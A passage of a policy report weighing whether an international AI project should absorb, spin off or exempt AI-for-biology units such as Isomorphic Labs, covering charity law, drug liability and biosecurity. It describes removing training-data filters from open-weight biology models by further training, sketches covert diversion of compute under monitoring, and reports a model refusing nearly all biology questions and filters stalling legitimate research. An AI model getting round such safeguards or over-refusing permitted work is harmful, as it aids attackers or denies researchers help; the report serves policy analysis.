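Biohub describes itself as a 501(c)(3) medical research organisation, a type of charity under US tax law. It has no shareholders to buy out, and its founders cannot take back its assets or keep the money from a sale. US tax rules require such an organisation's assets to go to charitable purposes even after it closes.

Biohub could probably give its protein models to an international project that promised to publish them for science. It could not sell them cheaply to a company owned by its founders or managers, and any other buyer would probably have to pay a fair price too. State attorneys general supervise charities and can challenge a transfer in court. If donors attached conditions to their gifts, Biohub would have to follow them or ask a court to change them.

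If the US government seized Biohub's models, the compensation would go to the charity, which would have to spend it on research. This makes absorption less of a financial threat to Biohub than to Isomorphic's investors. Fair compensation would be hard to calculate, though, because Biohub gives its best models away and their market price is close to zero.

EvolutionaryScale was easier to sell before its team joined Biohub, because it was a public benefit corporation with shareholders who could accept an offer. A government deciding where to put a spun-off science unit could choose a charity to stop a frontier lab from buying it later.

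### Who answers for a harmful drug?

In Britain, a patient harmed by a defective medicine can claim under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 without proving that anyone was careless. The claim is normally against a company that manufactured the medicine, put its name on it or imported it. The company can escape liability if scientists could not have discovered the defect at the time the company supplied the medicine. Designing a molecule does not by itself make someone the manufacturer, so an international project that only designed drugs might not be liable under the Act.

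The patient could still sue the drug company, but the project's immunity might stop the company from recovering its losses. International organisations have this immunity so that no member country can control them through lawsuits. In 2016 a US appeals court rejected a claim by Haitians over the cholera that UN peacekeepers had brought to their country, because the UN had not waived its immunity.

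Some organisations have less protection. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), Indian fishermen and farmers sued an arm of the World Bank over a power plant it had financed. The US Supreme Court held that such organisations have the same immunity as foreign governments, which people can sue over some commercial activities. Lower courts still dismissed the case because the important events had taken place in India. An American patient's lawsuit could fail for the same reason if the project had designed the drug in Singapore.

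A drug company would probably refuse to make the project's molecules unless the project promised to cover claims arising from its own mistakes. That promise would need an exception to the project's immunity, or at least binding arbitration. The project could also set up a fund that pays injured patients without proof of fault. The World Health Organization helped create such a fund in 2021 for people in 92 poorer countries who suffered serious side effects from Covid vaccines supplied through the COVAX programme.

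Isomorphic would still be liable for injuries in earlier trials whether the project took the company's shares or only the engine. If the project took only the engine, Isomorphic might no longer have enough income to pay those claims. A government could require Alphabet or the project to guarantee them.

### How the duties differ

The table applies these rules to Isomorphic. Some entries are inferences, since no treaty or law yet deals with such a case.

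| Matter | Absorption | Forced spin-off | Exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to owners | Britain pays an amount reasonably related to value; treaties may require full market value | Alphabet keeps the sale price; the government probably adds nothing | Usually none |
| MGX and Temasek | Can claim if Britain takes their shares or Isomorphic's assets, though Temasek faces the security exception | Keep their shares if only Alphabet has to sell | Would have to prove indirect expropriation |
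| Patents and trade secrets | Stay in the company if the government takes shares; otherwise need separate transfers | Stay in the company, with new licences to or from Google where needed | Stay with the owner, subject to inspection and compulsory licences |
| Partners' contracts and data | Partners may be able to leave; old limits on data still apply | Partners may be able to leave; old limits on data still apply | Continue, though partners may have to agree to inspections |
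| Staff | Keep their employer after a share transfer; may need a new tribunal if the project employs them | Keep their employer | No change |
| Official approval | A new law, and agreement among the project's members | A new law, then a security review and perhaps a merger review of the buyer | Permits under the treaty |
| Harm from a drug | The manufacturer or importer answers; the project does so only if it gives up immunity | The companies answer | The companies answer |

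## Which choice carries the least danger?

Taking over companies' science units would do little to keep AI from helping someone make a biological weapon, because universities build most biology models and anyone can already download many of the capable ones. A takeover would do more to stop companies from continuing general AI research by presenting it as science, but it would also give one body control over tools that vaccine researchers everywhere might need in an epidemic. The balance of these dangers differs by unit, so the safest choice for Isomorphic Labs may be wrong for Google's AI co-scientist.

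### Few biology models have safeguards

Epoch AI's 2026 survey is the broadest count of what developers do to prevent misuse. The survey started with about 34,000 candidates from three databases of scientific papers. Language models screened the abstracts, then the full papers, and extracted details such as each model's size, training data and safeguards. This left 1,196 models. People reviewed the 72 most notable and checked every safeguard the language models had reported, but they did not check every model for missed safeguards.

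Only 3.2% of the models had any documented safeguard, such as refusing certain requests, limiting who can use the model, or leaving dangerous sequences out of the training data. The share was 95% among frontier language models and 1.4% among all the others, which works out to about 17 of more than 1,100 biology-specific models. Of those, about eleven used safety techniques applied after training, six filtered their training data, and only one screened requests while running, the method frontier labs rely on most.

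Epoch counted safeguards without testing them, and it warns that some are easy to remove. The low share of tools with safeguards is also less alarming than it looks, because most biological tools pose little risk, according to Halstead's early analysis, *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. For example, a model that predicts whether a molecule will dissolve has little need for a safeguard against bioterrorism.

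The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse. Of that 23%, 61.5% were fully open source, so about 14% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse and were open to anyone.

#### Why filtering fails once the weights are public

The developers of Evo 2 and of the downloadable version of ESM3 left certain sequences from viruses and other pathogens out of the training data, which should make the models worse at predicting or designing such sequences. But anyone with the weights can train the model further on the missing data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes a study in which researchers got around a filter this way. Such training would probably fall below a treaty's training threshold.

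*Deep Ignorance* (2025) assesses filtering more favorably for general-purpose language models. It concludes that filtering can be a key part of protecting models with public weights, whereas techniques applied after training typically fail to remove unwanted knowledge thoroughly. Both findings could be right, because a filter may stop someone with little expertise or data but only delay a team that has both.

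A takeover could therefore affect only later models, and it would change little at Isomorphic, whose drug-design engine is already private. A new owner could also make misuse easier. A charity that publishes its models, as Biohub does, is ideal for open science but may be the riskiest owner for a model that could help design a pathogen.

### How much would AI help an attacker?

Anthropic is among those most worried. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it said that its general-purpose model Claude Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give an attacker significant help not available elsewhere. A month later, it tested the more capable Claude Mythos 5.1 with expert attackers, automated tests and an exercise that paired biologists with AI specialists. It concluded that the model still fell short of the next risk level in the company's safety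 policy, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

Outside tests have also had mixed results. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested a frontier model before its release in April 2026, with the developer's biology filter switched off. The model beat every human expert on tests of knowledge, but the results were less conclusive on tasks it had to carry out with software. The *International AI Safety Report* says controlled studies suggest that AI gives substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone, though larger studies are still needed to confirm this.

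Sceptics argue that laboratory work is still an obstacle. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, finds that the gap between what AI can do on a computer and carrying out experiments physically "remains a significant constraint". Halstead notes that thousands of people could already make a virus from scratch without AI, so the issue is how much AI adds. But the gap may be narrowing. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that frontier models are making parts of an expert's judgement cheap and available on demand. Its index of biological ability includes troubleshooting laboratory work, where a beginner would most need help.

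Some people do seem to be trying to use AI to develop biological weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons* reports five suspected attempts at gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. These cases are evidence of interest and of what a lab can see when it monitors its users, but they do not establish that Claude's help would have been decisive.

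The danger may be greatest when a general-purpose model operates specialised tools. Halstead expected such models to let people without programming skills use biological software. Anthropic has since given Mythos 5.1 protein-design tools that anyone can download, and nearly 50% of its designs attached to their targets in laboratory tests, compared with a typical 10–15%. The purpose was medical, but the test also shows how much a capable operator can do with these tools.

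Governments can't recall those tools, but they can still control access to the general-purpose models that are best at using them. An international project would control future models of this kind whether or not it absorbed the science units. This is a strong argument against taking over Isomorphic to prevent misuse, since most of the protection would come from controls on models like Claude and Gemini.

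### How AI research could leak out through science

A science unit could also undermine a treaty without doing any work on pathogens. In his Forethought note on differential development, MacAskill argues that once AI can fully automate AI research, progress would probably become extremely fast. Governments would have little time to respond, and a small lead over rivals could become decisive. If a company kept working towards automating AI research inside an exempted drug-design team, the project's monopoly would be much weaker.

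**People** are the simplest route. An engineer who has trained a large protein model knows how to keep thousands of chips busy, find errors in a long run and prepare huge amounts of data. Training a general-purpose model takes the same skills. Under a training ban, science units would be among the few private employers where engineers could keep practising them. Frontier labs already recruit in this field, as Anthropic did when it bought Coefficient Bio. Inspectors could check training runs more easily than conversations between former colleagues.

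**Methods** can move just as easily. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes how an internal general-purpose model rewrote the code of more than 30 open biology models in just under four weeks and made them about four times as fast on average. The faster models help biologists, but the work is machine-learning engineering, and some of the techniques would presumably speed up language models too, since many protein models have a similar design. A company could also train an AI system on the record of which changes worked, so that it finds more of them. AlphaEvolve raises the same problem, since it has worked on both mathematics and Gemini's training code.

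**Computing power** is the route that inspectors can see best. Suppose a science organisation had 10,000 chips, the number Biohub plans to have, and each was as powerful as an H100. With the MIRI draft's assumptions about speed, they would perform:

10,000 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 9.9 × 10^18 operations per second

Secretly diverting 5% of that capacity for a year would provide about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three-quarters of Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. The MIRI draft would require such a cluster to be in a monitored data centre, where inspectors would have a reasonable chance of noticing the diversion. A run of that size would be far below the limit in MacAskill's draft treaty, so nobody would need to hide it.

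#### What a spin-off would close, and what it would lose

An exemption would leave all these routes open. The unit could still share offices, software and managers with its parent's general AI teams, and monitoring training runs would catch only part of what passed between them.

A spin-off would close some of them. The new company would have its own code and computers, and the parent could use them only under a contract that inspectors could read. Staff would at least have to resign to move between the two. But engineers would keep their knowledge, and the new company might start general AI research itself if its investors thought it would be profitable.

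The separation would also take the unit away from the frontier lab's safety staff. At Anthropic, safety staff test whether models will help with weapons, train the classifiers that intercept risky requests, and investigate suspicious users. A company of 50 people, the size of EvolutionaryScale when it joined Biohub, would struggle to do all this alongside its biology work.

Epoch's figures are consistent with this worry but do not prove it. Frontier language models have safeguards much more often than biology-specific models, perhaps because their developers have more money, face more public pressure or sell more dangerous products. Independent developers can also take precautions. EvolutionaryScale was independent when it filtered ESM3's data, and the Arc Institute assessed Evo 2's risks before releasing it. In an earlier Epoch survey of more than 360 models, Villalobos and Atanasov found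 that the most capable biological models tended to have more safeguards, citing ESM3 and AlphaFold 3 as examples. A government could require a spun-off unit to pay for its own biosecurity team, or to buy that service from its former parent for a few years.

Absorption would be best at stopping leaks to companies, because everyone with the relevant skills would work inside the same secure organisation. But it would also bring in more people, such as protein chemists, who do not need access to the weights of the most advanced general-purpose model and whom a foreign intelligence service could bribe or threaten. MAGIC's compartments would reduce this risk if the project kept the biologists in a compartment of their own.

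### One guardian for dangerous models

Putting dangerous biological models in the project's custody has advantages. Guards and engineers would have fewer copies to protect, nobody could publish the weights on impulse, and the project could cut off a suspicious user from all the models at once. Today, a scientist whom Anthropic blocks can try another company's model or one with public weights.

But if one organisation controls all access, one decision can stop everyone's work. In June 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after an Amazon research report described ways around Fable 5's safeguards. When the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide but Mythos 5 only for an initial group of approved American organisations, according to HLTH (2026). Scientists who lost access could use another frontier lab's models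 in the meantime, but under a single project they would have no equally good alternative.

Outsiders, who see little even now, would also find it harder to check the project's work. SecureBio had about a week with the model it tested in April. Mythos 5 was not public, so independent testers could not evaluate it, and when one of them, Vals AI, put biology and cybersecurity questions to Fable 5, the model refused nearly 100% of them, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported. Competition at least gives each lab a reason to look for flaws in the others' products, as Amazon's report suggests. A monopoly would need a treaty clause giving outside testers access, because its members might prefer not to hear about problems.

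#### Slower vaccines

The same knowledge often serves both defence and attack. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic also cites captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed after isolating toxic components of snake venom.

Anthropic's record gives some idea of how long it takes to build a filter that lets such research through. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it thought misuse could be catastrophic and did not want to delay the model for everyone else. In August it narrowed the filter, and the system then passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. This mostly helped patients, students and doctors. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional biologists had to wait for a separate programme, which enrolled its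 first participants in September.

Anthropic had good reasons to hurry because it had competitors and paying customers. An international project would have neither, and under MacAskill's design it would need a two-thirds vote to release a model. In an epidemic, a delay of a few months could lead to many deaths. The project could prepare by approving vaccine laboratories in advance and giving its director the power to widen access in an emergency.

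Governments themselves might also misuse the models. Anthropic cites a 2026 assessment by the US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A body run by governments would therefore need protection from its own members as well as from terrorists. MacAskill's proposal to divide the encrypted weights among the founders would stop any one founder from taking a model, but it would not stop a member's scientists from asking the model questions under a medical pretext.

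### Arrangements between takeover and exemption

#### Access for vetted scientists

Frontier labs already offer an option between public release and secrecy. Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while life scientists have to apply for Mythos through a verification programme. Those who pass get safeguards designed for professional research, and protections in other fields stay on. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to look for misuse, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The company is also introducing a system that runs automated checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. That could suit a drug company that would never send its results to an international inspectorate.

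OpenAI has a similar programme. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply for their organisation, and the research must fit the institution's mission, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research*. The company concedes in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some legitimate researchers. The approach also works for a domain-specific model, provided its owner keeps the weights private. Google DeepMind, for instance, lets only selected researchers use AlphaProteo, which designs proteins.

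An international project could adopt this system without owning any science units. It would hold the general-purpose model and decide which laboratories could use it for sensitive biology, while Isomorphic and its competitors would remain private customers.

However, vetting only establishes who someone is and where they work. The people Anthropic blocked in September were also scientists, and some probably had respectable affiliations, so monitoring after approval matters at least as much as the application form. Nationality can also distort who gets approved. Anthropic developed its life-science programme with the US government, and at first only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Under a treaty, a laboratory in a poor country outside the project might have the least chance of approval even if it had the best reason to study a local outbreak.

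Vetting also achieves little if an equally good model is free to download. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* makes this point about today's models, since only a few closed ones have the strongest protection. A training ban would help by preventing new open models from catching up. The same study found that a model can become safer without refusing more harmless questions, so scientists' present frustrations can be avoided without weakening security.

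#### Custody of only the most dangerous models

The project could instead take only the biological models that pose the greatest risk. The study in the *International AI Safety Report* gives a rough idea of how many that might be. If 23% of the leading tools have high potential for misuse and 38.5% of those are not fully open, taking custody could still make a clear difference for about 9% of leading tools. The true figure may be smaller, because some tools that are not fully open may still have public weights.

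Identifying the right models would be difficult. Halstead doubts that computation is a good guide to biological risk, because biological tools differ so much from one another. The pathogen clause in MacAskill's rule, which applies only above a very high threshold, would therefore miss them. Testing is also hazardous, because finding out whether a model can design a dangerous new virus might require asking it for one and then making the virus. Halstead suggests that governments start by regularly reviewing published papers for signs of dangerous abilities and keep the results private.

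Halstead also recommends requiring companies that make DNA to screen every order, so that a person with a dangerous design can't buy the physical material. This would work whoever owned the model, and it would cover models that are already public. The Belfer Center at Harvard notes that screening requirements in the United States don't bind the whole private market. Screening software will also have to improve as designs become less like known pathogens.

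### Comparing the three kinds of unit

The table separates claims supported by surveys and past events from claims supported only by argument. No one has measured how a change of ownership affects any of these dangers, so even the entries marked as data are indirect evidence.

| Kind of unit | Absorption | Spin-off | Exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate company with private models, such as Isomorphic | **Data:** its models are already private. **Argument:** little gain against misuse, and one body controls its research | **Argument:** fewer links to Google's AI teams, but less help from their safety staff | **Argument:** people and methods can pass to Google, so inspectors must watch both |
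| Internal team with domain-specific models, such as AlphaFold's successors | **Data:** public weights stay public. **Argument:** the project could keep new models secret, including harmless ones | **Data:** Biohub's models became more open after they changed hands. **Argument:** a new owner might release something dangerous | **Data:** few biology models have safeguards. **Argument:** a large parent can afford to add them |
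| Tool that runs on a general-purpose model, such as the AI co-scientist | **Data:** the June suspension showed how one decision can cut off users. **Argument:** the fewest routes for leaks | **Argument:** a second copy of the weights to protect, or continued dependence on the first | **Data:** 95% of frontier language models have safeguards. **Argument:** science offers cover for AI research |

For Isomorphic, absorption looks like the most dangerous of the three choices, because it would concentrate power without preventing much misuse. A spin-off is probably somewhat safer than an exemption if the company keeps a competent biosecurity team. If Isomorphic would lose that team in a spin-off, an exemption with strict limits on contact with Google's AI researchers may be safer.

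The case for leaving AlphaFold's successors outside the project is nearly as strong, but someone should review each new model before its owner publishes the weights. That review matters more than whether the owner is Google, a charity or a government.

The co-scientist is different because most of its risks come from Gemini. Whoever controls Gemini's successors should also run the safeguards for scientific users, and a spin-off would split those jobs between two organisations. If the project took over the model, it could leave the biologists with their current employers and give them vetted access. Keeping an older model running outside the project would give the biologists a backup.
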